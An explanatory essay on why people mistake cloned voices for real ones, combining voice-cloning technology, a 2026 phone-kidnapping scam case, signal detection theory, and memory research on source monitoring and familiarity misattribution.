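# Why people accept cloned voices as genuine, and what that means for persuasion by AI

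## What does it mean to mistake a synthetic voice for a real one?

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a specific real person. Computers have been able to talk for more than fifty years, but for most of that time they sounded mechanical and did not imitate anyone in particular. In 2016 Google's WaveNet showed that a neural network could generate lifelike speech, and later systems learned to copy a chosen person's voice from a few seconds of audio (Sun, Yang and Lyu, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, 2026). People use clones for dubbing, for games and for restoring voices that patients have lost to illness. They also use them to deceive, as when voters received robocalls imitating President Biden's voice during the 2024 US primaries.

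Listeners often mistake a cloned voice for the real person's. Listening experiments measure how well people tell cloned speech from recorded speech and whether they identify a clone as the person it imitates. Much older research on memory is also relevant, because it examines how people work out where something came from and how a feeling of familiarity can mislead them.

One recent case shows how much the word "mistake" covers. On the morning of 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unfamiliar number. A man said he had her daughter and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. Then a woman came on the line, crying and apologising. Del Mastro (2026) wrote "IT WAS HER VOICE" in *The Worst Day of My Life*, her testimony for *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), a July hearing of the Senate Aging Committee on fraud against older people.

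The man claimed to work for a Mexican drug cartel and kept her on the phone for five and a half hours. She drove from shop to shop wiring money to Mexico. When she locked her keys in the car, her husband came to fetch her and began sending money too. About four hours into the call, she heard the voice again: "I'm so sorry Mom, I love you." The couple had sent $5,400 by the time the man said their daughter was waiting at a store entrance. Their daughter wasn't there, and when Del Mastro called her, she answered from work.

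*Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026) reported that the voice was a clone, while *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (Leib, 2026) described this as suspected. "Suspected" is the better word, because the evidence is that the mother recognised her daughter's voice while her daughter was somewhere else. Today's tools make a clone a likely explanation, but a stranger sobbing on the phone might also have convinced a frightened parent, especially one who had just heard a question about panic attacks.

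### Human or machine, whose voice, and what to do

Whatever made the sound, Del Mastro faced three questions. The first was whether the voice was human, which researchers call an authenticity judgment. The second was whose voice it was. This is an identity judgment, which includes the simpler task of deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker. The third was whether to comply, which depends not only on the voice but also on threats, time pressure and what the listener stands to lose.

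People can be wrong about who is speaking and still not do what the caller asks. A Philadelphia lawyer named Schildhorn told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) about a call in which his son seemed to need bail money. "I know it was my son's voice," he said. He came close to wiring the money but didn't. A mother in IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Woman Heard Daughter Sobbing 'Mom' on the Phone* also misjudged who was speaking, but she got through to her daughter, who was at work, and paid nothing.

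By contrast, when Jennifer Wexton addressed the House in July 2024 through a clone of her earlier voice, everyone knew that a machine was producing the sound but still heard it as her. Wexton, then a member of Congress from Virginia, had lost her natural voice to a neurological disease. She had first relied on an ordinary text-to-speech app, which sounded, as ABC News put it, more like a robot than a human. Her colleague Don Beyer told NPR (2024) that the cloned voice was "not really a fake".

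A clone can also sound like a person without sounding like the right person. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played listeners pairs of recordings and asked whether the speaker was the same. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same person, 41% of the answers were "different". But so were 31% of the answers when both recordings were real and made on separate occasions, so the 41% is not all due to the cloning. Most of these listeners did not recognise the speakers, and strangers' voices are hard to match even in real recordings.

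### What the software does

Sun and colleagues sort voice-synthesis software by its input. Text-to-speech software takes written text, which one component converts into a sequence of speech sounds. An acoustic model then predicts how the energy at each frequency should change over time, and a vocoder turns that prediction into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

Voice conversion software extracts the words and the rise and fall of the pitch from one person's speech, then generates the sentence again with another person's vocal character. Because the words and much of the melody come from the person speaking, a fraudster with some acting ability could in principle make the cloned voice sob.

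In the survey's narrower sense, voice cloning is text-to-speech with one more input, a speaker embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises how one person sounds. A separate network, usually one trained to tell speakers apart, computes the embedding from a reference recording. With different numbers, the same sentence comes out in another voice. In the everyday sense, converting speech into a particular person's voice is also cloning, and a listener on the phone has little way of knowing which method was used.

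The embedding is a large part of why clones became easy to make. Earlier systems needed a new database or new training for every voice. AIP Publishing's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) contrasts the hours a voice actor spends in a booth for an assistant like Siri with the ten seconds that can now be enough for a clone. Without any retraining, some newer systems treat the reference recording as an opening passage and generate more speech in the same voice, much as a language model continues a text.

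### How much speech a clone needs

Voice cloning can work with less than ten seconds of reference speech, as developers' tests with recordings of different lengths show. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), similarity to the target voice rose until the reference reached about four seconds and hardly improved after that, while below two seconds it dropped sharply. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), human raters gave clones an average similarity score of 3.87 when the reference was two seconds long, 3.94 at four seconds, 4.02 at six and 4.03 at eight, with a margin of about 0.1 on each figure. Voice conversion follows the same pattern. In *Rhythm Controllable and Efficient Zero-Shot Voice Conversion via Shortcut Flow Matching* (2025), references under two seconds gave closer matches than most rival systems did, and longer references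 helped until the gains levelled off.

The levelling-off point depends on the system, though. In *RSE-TTS* (2026), tests on 30 speakers showed similarity still rising as the voice sample grew from 12 to 24 seconds. Even the three-second clones drew on more than three seconds of audio, because the experimenters also used a second summary of the voice, computed from the full 24 seconds, in every test.

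Apart from the human ratings, these scores come from software that compares the clone with a real recording of the speaker. Tang and Groh checked eleven speech models against 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, and the best model accounted for 61% of the variation that any model could have explained. A plateau in the software's scores is therefore decent but not conclusive evidence of a plateau in what people hear.

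A few seconds of recorded speech capture mainly timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different on the same note. Capturing a person's manner of speaking takes longer. In *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave one system between 30 seconds and 30 minutes of each speaker. Speech rate, emphasis and intonation came closer to the speaker's real habits up to roughly ten minutes, while the timbre score barely changed. A parent knows a child's pauses as well as the child's timbre, which should give her some protection against a clone made from a short recording, though probably little when all she hears is a sob and an apology.

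News reports often say that cloning a voice requires three seconds of audio. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, traces that number to the security company McAfee. The research supports "a few seconds" but not a sharp threshold.

### Why percent correct misleads

To test how well people can tell cloned voices from real ones, an experimenter plays them a mixture of clones and real recordings and asks them to call each one real or fake. The percentage they get right is a poor summary because it combines two rates that can change separately: the hit rate H, the share of fakes that a listener calls fake, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of real recordings that the listener calls fake.

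In a hypothetical test, two listeners each hear 100 clones and 100 real recordings. Ana is suspicious and calls 90 of the clones fake, but also 50 of the real recordings. Ben is trusting and calls 50 of the clones and 10 of the real recordings fake. Each gets 140 of the 200 answers right, or 70%, but at these rates a scammer using a cloned voice would fool Ana one time in ten and Ben half the time.

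The percentage of correct judgments also depends on how many of the calls are clones. If only one call in a hundred were a clone, Ana would judge 504 out of 1,000 calls correctly and Ben 896, though neither had changed. Someone who never suspected a clone would judge 990 correctly.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar research in the 1950s, treats a listener's ability to tell clones from real voices separately from their tendency to answer "fake". It assumes that every clip arouses some suspicion and that clones arouse more on average. Suspicion varies among clips of both kinds, so the amounts form two overlapping bell curves, which have the same width in the simplest version of the theory. The listener answers "fake" whenever suspicion passes their own cut-off.

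Measure suspicion in standard deviations. Put the centre of the curve for real recordings at 0 and the centre of the curve for clones at d′ (read "d-prime"), and call the cut-off k. Now let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. F is the share of real recordings above the cut-off, which makes z(F) equal to −k. H is the share of clones above it, which makes z(H) equal to d′ − k. Subtract one from the other and the cut-off drops out:

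d′ = z(H) − z(F)

This is sensitivity, the distance between the two curves. It is 0 for a listener who can't tell clones from recordings at all. Averaging the two terms and reversing the sign gives the response bias:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

That works out to k − d′/2, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves. The listener leans towards "real" if c is positive and towards "fake" if it is negative. The table adds a third invented listener, Cleo, who leans neither way.

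| Listener | H | F | Percent correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.50 | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.10 | 70% | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| Cleo | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling real voices from synthetic ones, but their answers are biased in opposite directions. Cleo also scores 70%, but is somewhat worse than either of them at hearing the difference.

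In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), 300 listeners judged clips one at a time, half of them clones. On average they called 60.8% of the clones AI-generated and 67.4% of the real recordings real, so H is 0.608 and F is 0.326. That gives a d′ of about 0.73 and a c of about +0.09, which means low sensitivity and a slight lean towards "real". These figures come from group averages, and calculating d′ for each listener would give somewhat different ones. Some experimenters count "real" answers as the hits instead, which reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d′.

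### Why memory comes into it

To judge a voice, listeners have to compare it with something stored in memory. They compare a stranger's voice with a general idea of what humans sound like. Participants in the experiments behind *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* knew none of the speakers, and the researchers reasoned that they were judging each voice this way. Listeners compare a known voice with their memory of one person. *Familiarity and Voice Representation* reports that people keep hundreds of voices in long-term memory, and *Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity* argues that true recognition happens when a voice triggers a stored representation of a particular individual.

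Del Mastro's recognition was of this second, personal kind. The voice she heard matched her memory of her daughter's, and if it was a good clone, she was right about the match. But she also concluded that her daughter was on the line, which was a separate judgment about where the sound came from. Mimics and tape recorders aside, a close match used to be nearly conclusive, so people rarely had reason to notice this extra step. Psychologists call judgments about where a memory or experience came from source monitoring, and they were cataloguing its errors decades before anyone could clone a voice.

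## How do people work out where something they heard came from?

In 1981 Marcia Johnson, the psychologist behind much of this research, and Carol Raye asked how people tell a memory of something that happened from a memory of something they only thought about. They called this reality monitoring. Someone at a bus stop, for example, may be unsure whether they remember locking the back door or only meaning to. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) extended the idea to all the sources a memory can have. The review covers eyewitness testimony, people who mistake someone else's idea for their own, and readers who come to believe that fiction is fact.

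Their central claim is that memories carry no label of origin, so people have to infer the origin from what a memory contains. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, describe the clues a memory may contain, which include sights and sounds, a time and place, what the event meant, how it felt, and the person's own thinking, such as the effort of picturing something. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, give the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, and who will probably decide that it came from the radio rather than television.

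Memories of imagined events usually have weaker sights and sounds than memories of real ones, and stronger traces of the thinking that produced them. A memory full of sound therefore seems to come from something outside the person's own mind. These differences are only averages, and some dreams are more vivid than some real events. Johnson and Mitchell treat mistakes and correct answers as products of the same process, so people with healthy memories will make mistakes too.

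### Imagining words in the speaker's voice

Some theorists held that the mind tags each memory as "heard" or "imagined", and that people make mistakes when they lose the tag. Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988) saw a way to test this in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*. If people rely on tags, it shouldn't matter what an imagined voice sounds like. If they instead go by the qualities of the memory, an imagined voice that resembles a real one should cause more mistakes.

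In the first experiment, 24 students listened to a lab assistant say some words and imagined other words being spoken. One group imagined saying the words themselves, another imagined a second assistant saying them, and the rest imagined the same assistant they had been listening to. The experimenter chatted with each student for about three minutes, then gave them a surprise memory test. Half of the 60 test words were new, and the students had to say whether they had heard or imagined each word, or whether it was new.

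| Voice the students imagined | Students | Imagined words they called "imagined" | Imagined words they called "heard" | Source score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 8 | 79% | 12% | 0.89 |
| Another assistant's | 9 | 56% | 17% | 0.78 |
| The speaker's | 7 | 34% | 44% | 0.62 |

The source score is the share of recognised old words whose origin a student identified correctly, and random guessing would give 0.50. Students who imagined the speaker's voice scored badly, calling more of their imagined words "heard" than "imagined". Yet all three groups were about equally good at telling old words from new ones. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) explain in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* that people can recognise something from partial information but need more complete information to say where it came from.

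The groups were tiny, but a second experiment gave the same result. This time 15 women heard the assistant only on tape, and each imagined some words in her own voice and some in the assistant's. The source score was 0.75 for words imagined in their own voices and 0.64 for words imagined in the assistant's. Of the words they had imagined in the assistant's voice, they attributed 35% to the assistant and correctly identified 41% as imagined.

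Almost all the extra mistakes in the first experiment were imagined words that students took for heard ones. They seldom made the opposite mistake, whichever voice they had been imagining. Imagining a word in a particular speaker's voice made people more likely to attribute it to that speaker. A simple tag can't easily explain this. Johnson and colleagues also suspected that telephone calls would make people especially prone to confuse what someone said with what they imagined the person saying, because a call gives them so little to perceive.

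### Mixing up speakers

People also confuse similar sources when both are real people. In *Specific- and Partial-Source Memory* (Simons, Dodson and colleagues, 2004), 20 young adults listened to 140 trivia sentences read by two men and two women, and saw a photograph of the speaker with each sentence. They thought their task was to judge whether the speaker believed the sentence. In a surprise test, they then saw the old sentences mixed with 35 new ones and had to pick the right speaker or answer "new".

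Participants picked the right speaker for 44% of the old sentences. They credited 23% to the other speaker of the same sex and about 9% to each of the two speakers of the opposite sex, and said the rest were new. They were therefore about two and a half times as likely to wrongly credit the same-sex speaker as either opposite-sex speaker. The photographs complicate this a little, since participants may have confused faces as well as voices.

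People evidently often remembered that a man had spoken but not which man. Such partial information is often enough to identify a source. In *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring*, Hicks, Marsh and Ritschel asked people after each source judgment whether they remembered the details or just knew. For many of the correct judgments, people said they just knew. A vague impression of a young woman's voice will identify the speaker if only one young woman could have been speaking.

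Simons and colleagues also tested older adults, with an average age of about 70. They recognised as many sentences as the young adults but named the right speaker for only 29% of them. Of the sentences that one of the men had read, they credited 188 to him and 187 to the other man. A separate group of older adults who heard every sentence three times did as well as the young adults after one hearing. The results suggest that a 70-year-old might have trouble remembering which of several callers told her something. They provide little evidence about whether she would recognise her own daughter's voice, because all the speakers were strangers.

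### Quick judgments and slow ones

People usually judge where something came from without noticing. They settle on the source that seems to fit whatever comes to mind, which psychologists call a heuristic judgment. In *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, Earhart and Roberts (2014) give the example of someone who knows who told them something because they recall it in that person's voice, a shortcut that a cloned voice exploits.

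Systematic judgments are slower. People search for more memories, consider what was possible and look for contradictions. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that weekend. The memory itself hasn't changed, but it can't be right. People can also use evidence from outside memory, such as an old train ticket that confirms a trip.

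People usually put effort into working out a source when a mistake would have serious consequences, and otherwise judge quickly. Johnson and Mitchell report more errors when people are short of time or have divided attention. Emotion can cause errors earlier, during the event itself, because people who attend to their own feelings take in fewer of the details that would later help them identify the source.

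People are often very sure about sources they have wrong, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Sanders, Cowell and colleagues, in *Boosting confidence without boosting performance*, describe evidence that strengthening people's memory for the content alone can produce more of these confident errors. Somebody who clearly remembers what a caller said may feel just as sure who the caller was, without having any better evidence for it.

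How much evidence people demand before deciding where they heard something depends on what they are doing. "I think it was Anna who told me" is good enough for gossip, but not for testimony in court. How much they demand also depends on what they expect. Johnson and Mitchell describe a 1981 experiment by Brewer and Treyens in which people waited briefly in an office and later tried to recall what was in it. They tended to remember books, which offices usually have but this one didn't, and to forget a skull that was there.

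Expectation can even lead people to remember a voice saying a word that nobody spoke. People who hear a list such as "thread, haystack, sharp" often remember hearing "needle" as well, presumably because they thought of it while listening. In *Illusory recollection of voices*, Roediger, McDermott and colleagues (2004) played lists of related words in one of two voices and then asked which voice had spoken each word. Listeners assigned particular voices to words that were not on the lists.

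### Separating memory from guesswork

If people fill gaps with whatever seems plausible, a correct answer doesn't prove that they remembered the source. *TreeBUGS* (Heck, Arnold and Arnold, 2017) uses data from an experiment designed around this problem, in which 84 people learned statements from a doctor and a lawyer. Some statements were typical of doctors, some of lawyers and some of neither, and each speaker made half of each kind. Someone who has forgotten who made a medical statement will probably guess the doctor, and in this experiment would be right half the time. According to *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, expectations affect remembering and guessing in different ways, so researchers need to measure the two separately.

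They do this with a multinomial model, which treats each answer as the end of a chain of steps that each happen with some probability. Suppose that a listener has heard statements from speakers A and B and later has to label each statement "A", "B" or "new". The model uses these probabilities:

- D: the listener recognises an old statement as old.
- d: having recognised it, the listener also remembers who said it.
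- a: having recognised it without remembering who said it, the listener guesses A.
- b: having failed to recognise it, the listener guesses that it is old anyway.
- g: after that guess, the listener guesses A.

A listener can wrongly credit B's statement to A by two routes. They may recognise the statement, forget the speaker and guess A, which has probability D(1 − d)a. Or they may fail to recognise it, guess that it is old and then guess A, which has probability (1 − D)bg. Adding these gives the total:

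P("A" when B spoke) = D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg

An invented listener recognises four statements out of five, often forgets who said them and leans towards A, with D = 0.8, d = 0.3, a = 0.7, b = 0.2 and g = 0.7. When B made the statement, the first route to answering "A" contributes 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.392 and the second 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.028, for a total of 0.42. The chance of correctly answering "B" is also 0.42, so despite recognising most statements, the listener is as likely to credit B's words to A as to B. The remaining 0.16 is the chance of answering "new".

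Better memory for the source would help a good deal. If d rises to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the probability of wrongly answering "A" falls to about 0.25. Fairer guessing would also help. With d back at 0.3 and both a and g at 0.5, the probability is 0.30. But for statements that A did make, fairer guessing lowers the chance of a correct answer from 0.66 to 0.54, assuming that the listener remembers both speakers equally well. This trade-off resembles the one between suspicious Ana and trusting Ben.

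Researchers work backwards from people's answers to estimate the probabilities. The full model has eight unknowns, because listeners may remember A's and B's statements unequally well and may also recognise new statements as new. But three kinds of statement and three possible answers give only six independent numbers, as Heck and colleagues explain, so researchers have to assume that some of the probabilities are equal.

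Simons and colleagues fitted a version of the model with an extra step for remembering the speaker's sex when the exact speaker was forgotten. For the young adults, D was 0.80 and d was 0.27, quite close to the invented listener's values. When they recognised a sentence but couldn't remember the speaker, they remembered the speaker's sex with a probability of 0.47. For the older adults who had heard each sentence once, D was also 0.80, but d was only 0.07 and the probability of remembering the speaker's sex was 0.23. Most of the older adults' correct answers about the exact speaker must have been guesses, some of them helped by knowing the speaker's sex.

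### What a clone gives the listener to go on

No published experiment seems to have tested the source-monitoring framework on cloned voices, so applying it to a phone call is an inference. Deborah Del Mastro's call is a useful case because its details are on record.

A clone reproduces the person's timbre and, if the recording is long enough, some of their rhythm and emphasis. People rely on these details in the quick judgment that Earhart and Roberts describe, in which hearing the voice is enough to know the person. In the experiments on imagined voices, people were more likely to credit the speaker when the voice they imagined resembled the speaker's. With a clone, the listener hears a real sound that resembles the speaker's voice much more closely.

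A cloned voice can't supply the circumstances in which a daughter normally calls. The number was unfamiliar, and on a weekday morning the daughter would ordinarily have been at work. The caller had to explain both, and a kidnapping did so. It also explained the crying and why the daughter's voice was heard so briefly before the man took over again. A fraudster who claimed that she was calling for a chat would have had a harder time.

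The cloning software also contains none of the mother and daughter's years of shared memories, which a longer conversation would have drawn on. But the man could ask whether the daughter had panic attacks without knowing anything about her. The mother could then connect the question with her daughter, while the sobbing gave her strong feelings of her own to attend to.

In reality monitoring, people can also look for traces of their own thinking, which are a good sign that they imagined something. That clue can't help a listener tell a daughter's real voice from a cloned one, because both come from outside the listener.

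If a clone were perfect, nothing in the sound would separate the daughter from the copy, and the listener would have only plausibility to go on. In the model's terms, d would be zero and the answer would depend entirely on a, the listener's readiness to guess "my daughter". The comparison is loose, since the model describes memory for a list of statements. It also understates the listener's difficulty, because experimenters tell participants which sources are possible. A parent who has never considered that a stranger might have a copy of her child's voice has only one candidate, her child.

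Slow, systematic judgment would have avoided these problems. The whereabouts of Del Mastro's daughter that morning settled the matter, just as Frank's absence settled the question about the party. The Connecticut mother found out where her own daughter was with one call to her at work. Johnson and Mitchell expect people to reason more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences, as it would have here. But Del Mastro was also frightened, hurried and distracted, all of which make mistakes more likely. The framework accounts for both pressures but doesn't predict which will prevail, so it would have fitted equally well if she had hung up and called her daughter.

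### Where the framework stops

Johnson and her colleagues built their framework to explain memories, and it suits some questions about cloned voices better than others. It fits the question of whose voice someone is hearing fairly well, because the listener can only answer by comparing the sound with remembered speech. But the classic experiments test whether people remember who said a word some minutes earlier, not whether they can tell who is speaking now. The framework would better fit a person trying to recall a month later whether the bank or a caller imitating the bank told her to move her savings.

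Judging whether a voice is a machine's differs from remembering where something came from, because the listener is still hearing the sound and there may be no past event to trace. Garrison and colleagues do suggest that the two processes overlap. Patients with schizophrenia often do badly on tests of whether they heard or imagined something, even when their recognition memory is intact, and some of them hear voices that are really their own thoughts. But these patients have trouble telling what is inside the head from what is outside it, and a cloned voice and a human speaker are both outside it.

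## Why can a feeling of familiarity point to the wrong source?

A woman on a bus is certain that she knows the man across the aisle, but she doesn't remember that he is her butcher until she gets off. Memory researchers often use this example, known as the butcher-on-the-bus phenomenon. The woman has familiarity, the feeling of having met something before, but for most of the journey she lacks recollection, the memory of the particular circumstances. Source-monitoring research deals mostly with those circumstances and how people infer a source from them. But familiarity can be strong even when no circumstances come to mind, and people may then attribute it to the wrong cause.

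In the 1980s the psychologist Larry Jacoby and his colleagues argued that something feels familiar when people notice that it comes easily and infer that they have met it before. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Tam (2006), in *Fluency-Based Production and Memorability-Based Reduction of False Alarms in Recognition Memory*, traces the argument to experiments in which words flashed on a screen for 35 milliseconds. People identified a word more accurately if they had read it before, even a day earlier.

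When people take the ease of reading or hearing something as a sign that they have met it before, they are usually right, because familiar things are easier to process. But a word can also be easy to read because the print is sharp, and a voice can be easy to follow because the phone line is clear. Mistaking that kind of ease for a sign of past acquaintance is called familiarity misattribution. Whittlesea (1993) wrote in *Illusions of Familiarity* that feelings of familiarity "are not direct products of memory".

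### How Sebastian Weisdorf became famous

People can also make the opposite mistake, attributing a feeling of familiarity to something else when it comes from a past encounter. Jacoby's group showed this with names. Students read aloud a list that included the names of people nobody had heard of, such as Sebastian Weisdorf and Valerie Marsh. Later they saw those names again, mixed with new unknown names and moderately famous ones such as Christopher Wren and Minnie Pearl, and judged whether each person was famous. The experimenters tried to choose famous people whom most students would know to be famous without being able to say why, so the students had little to go on except how familiar a name felt.

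In the best-known version, Jacoby, Kelley, Brown and Jasechko (1989) let a day pass between the list and the test. According to Macmillan's *Memory for Names*, a textbook page, the students leaned towards calling names from the list famous whether or not they were. Jacoby's explanation is that people who have just read the list can remember that Weisdorf was on it and dismiss him, but by the next day their memory of the list has faded more than the name's familiarity.

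Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, produced a similar effect without the wait by having some students listen for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits while they read the names aloud. All the students then learned that nobody on the list was famous, so anyone who remembered a name from the list could be sure that person was not famous. In a further experiment, students read the list without distraction, and some of them did the digit task during the fame test instead.

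| Condition | Famous names called famous | New unknown names called famous | Unknown names from the list called famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list with full attention | 62% | 31% | 19% |
| Read the list while listening to digits | 49% | 17% | 27% |
| Judged fame with full attention | 54% | 18% | 13% |
| Judged fame while listening to digits | 49% | 14% | 28% |

Students who paid full attention to a list of names were less likely to call an unknown name famous if it had been on the list, but students who did a second task at the same time were more likely to.

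On a later memory test, students who had listened to digits while reading the list recognised only 30% of its names, against 63% for the others. The distracted students were also warier of calling anyone famous, including people who were, perhaps because they sensed that their memory was poor. To allow for this, Jacoby and colleagues estimated how often students answered "famous" to names they didn't recognise. The estimates were 31% for new names and 51% for names from the list among attentive students, and 19% and 39% among distracted students. Reading a name once added 20 percentage points in both groups, so distraction had damaged recollection but not familiarity.

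The estimates are rough because they combine averages from two tests of small groups. But an experiment with 64 students supported the same conclusion. Half of the names on its list were famous, so remembering that a name was on the list didn't help students judge whether it was famous. Reading an unknown name beforehand raised its chance of being judged famous from about 14% to 25%, with or without the digits.

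The researchers also dropped eleven students who couldn't keep up with the digit task while judging fame. Their answers were much like those of the undistracted students, perhaps because they couldn't stop checking the names against the list. Jacoby had the same trouble when he tried the task himself.

### Ease from another cause

In false fame, the feeling of familiarity comes from a real encounter. Jacoby and Whitehouse (1989) tested whether people could have that feeling without one. People studied a list of words and then took a recognition test. Just before each test word, something flashed on the screen for 16 milliseconds, too briefly to read. When it was the same word, people more often said that the test word had been on the list, even if it hadn't. The flash had made the word easier to read, and people who didn't know about the flash thought it was easy to read because they had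 seen it on the list.

When the first word stayed on the screen long enough to read, the effect reversed. People knew why the test word was easy to read, and they overcorrected, calling it "old" less often than a test word that followed a different word. Higham and Vokey (2000), in *Judgment heuristics and recognition memory*, report how often people called a test word "old" when it had not been on the list but followed a copy of itself. The rate was 36% when people couldn't read the copy and 24% when they could. In a second experiment, the rates were 26% and 21%.

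Whittlesea, Jacoby and Girard (1990) produced a similar illusion by showing words through a pattern that partly hid them. When the pattern was slightly thinner, people read a word faster and were more likely to say they had just seen it in a rapid series of seven words. When asked instead how dense the pattern was, people judged it thinner over words they had just seen. Tam describes a similar result with sound, in which background noise seemed quieter behind a sentence people had encountered before. In each case people attributed the ease of reading or hearing to whatever the experimenter had asked them about.

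The same confusion can affect judgments about source. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (Huang and Shanks, 2021) describes experiments by Kurilla in which people first saw some words and heard others. A hidden flash of a word just before its test made them more likely to say they had seen it earlier, but no more likely to say they had heard it. Still, ease of processing is often a good guide to source. In Huang and Shanks's own experiments, people identified a word faster on trials where they got its source right.

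### Why the ease has to be surprising

According to the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis, which Whittlesea and Williams proposed in 1998, people constantly compare how easily they take something in with how easily they expect to. When the two don't match, they look for a reason, and if they settle on past experience, they get a feeling of familiarity. This would explain why people don't feel a rush of familiarity every time they look at their own front door, which they expect to recognise easily. They also expect to recognise their butcher behind his counter, but on the bus he seems to be a stranger who is surprisingly easy to recognise, so he feels familiar.

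Whittlesea and Williams tested people's memory for ordinary words such as CURTAIN, easily read nonsense words such as HENSION, and awkward nonsense words such as STOFWUS. People falsely claimed to have seen the easily read nonsense words more often than the other two kinds. The explanation is that people expect nonsense to be hard to read, so they mistake the unexpected ease of reading HENSION for familiarity. Experiments in *The discrepancy-attribution hypothesis* (2001) extended the idea to things other than words, and showed that noticing a discrepancy isn't automatic but depends on the attitude people take to the task.

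Tam doubted that surprise explains the HENSION result. In four experiments she varied, among other things, what people heard about their reading speed and how meaningful the items were, and surprise did not appear to cause the false memories. She suggests that ordinary words are more memorable. People who don't remember seeing CURTAIN can reject it by reasoning that they would have remembered it, but they can't reject HENSION on those grounds. She set out to challenge only the surprise explanation, not the hypothesis as a whole. Other findings support the idea that the effect of ease depends on contrast with other items. Illusions of recognition are stronger when only a few items on a test are unusually easy, and experimenters have failed to find them when one group got the easy items and another got the hard ones.

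### Putting numbers on recollection and familiarity

The false-fame experiments set recollection against familiarity, and in 1991 Jacoby published the process-dissociation procedure, which measures both. In one version, people see one list of words and then hear another. In the inclusion test, they say yes to any word from either list. In the exclusion test, they say yes only to words they heard.

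The measurement uses the words they saw. In the inclusion test, people say yes to one of these words if they recollect it or if, failing that, it feels familiar. In the exclusion test, recollecting the word is a reason to say no, so they wrongly say yes only when it feels familiar and they don't recollect it. Let R be the probability of recollection and F the probability of familiarity:

inclusion = R + F(1 − R)

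exclusion = F(1 − R)

This F is not the false-alarm rate, which had the same letter in the formulas for d′. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives R, and F follows:

R = inclusion − exclusion

F = exclusion / (1 − R)

Suppose someone says yes to 80% of the seen words in the inclusion test and 30% in the exclusion test. Then R is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and F is 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. This person recollects half the words, and 60% feel familiar.

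The term F(1 − R) is the weak point because it assumes that recollection and familiarity are independent, so that a word is as likely to feel familiar when people recollect it as when they don't. This assumption is hard to check because people give the same answer to a recollected word whether or not it also feels familiar.

If every recollected word also felt familiar, then of 100 words, 50 would be both recollected and familiar. Adding the 30 that got through the exclusion test would make the true F 0.8. If recollected words never felt familiar, F would be 0.3. The two test scores are compatible with any value from 0.3 to 0.8, and 0.6 is right only if recollection and familiarity are independent. The estimate of R doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does require people to recollect equally well in both tests.

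Dodson and Johnson (1996), in *Some problems with the process-dissociation approach to memory*, found other faults, drawing on Marcia Johnson's own source-monitoring framework. That framework treats memory for a source as a matter of degree, whereas the process-dissociation equations treat recollection as all or nothing. Jacoby himself found that the method breaks down under some conditions. When people retrieved words directly, dividing their attention lowered recollection and left familiarity about the same, much as with false fame. When they instead thought of possible words and then checked whether they recognised them, the estimates changed in paradoxical ways.

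Yonelinas (2001) compared three ways of measuring familiarity and recollection and found that the three agreed. Familiarity varied by degrees, as signal detection theory describes, while recollection either happened or didn't. Some researchers doubt that these are two separate processes. Huang and Shanks explain the rival view that memories differ only in strength and that recollection is what strong memories feel like.

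The classic effects have replicated fairly well. Jacoby and colleagues' results with names largely matched those Neely and Payne had reported in 1983, and other laboratories reproduced the reversal in the Jacoby and Whitehouse experiment. In a small 1993 study by Rajaram, the hidden flash made people more likely to say they just knew a word, but not that they remembered seeing it. Huang and Shanks report that several larger studies have since found that the flash increases "know" responses more than "remember" responses.

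Small changes to the procedure can reverse the effect, however. When Higham and Vokey asked people to name the flashed word, those who succeeded were more likely to call the test word "old", apparently because they took their success as a sign that they had studied the word. In another experiment, some flashes were much longer than others, which gave people an obvious alternative explanation for their success. Naming the flashed word then made them less likely to call the test word "old".

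### Are cloned voices unusually easy to take in?

If clones were easier to process than ordinary speech, listeners might mistake some of that ease for familiarity with the speaker. There is good evidence that some clones are easier to understand, but so far none that listeners make this mistake.

The main evidence comes from an experiment by Patti Adank and Han Wang, described in *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments than real humans* (Dolan, 2026). They cloned ten English speakers with the commercial service ElevenLabs. Eighty listeners each heard 40 sentences from the real speakers and 40 from the clones, with static at four levels, and typed what they heard. They got 67.5% of the clones' words right and 54.1% of the real speakers' words. The "up to 20%" that AIP Publishing announced is the largest gap, not the average. The researchers gave the software several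 minutes of speech from each person, so a clone made from a few seconds might not have the same advantage.

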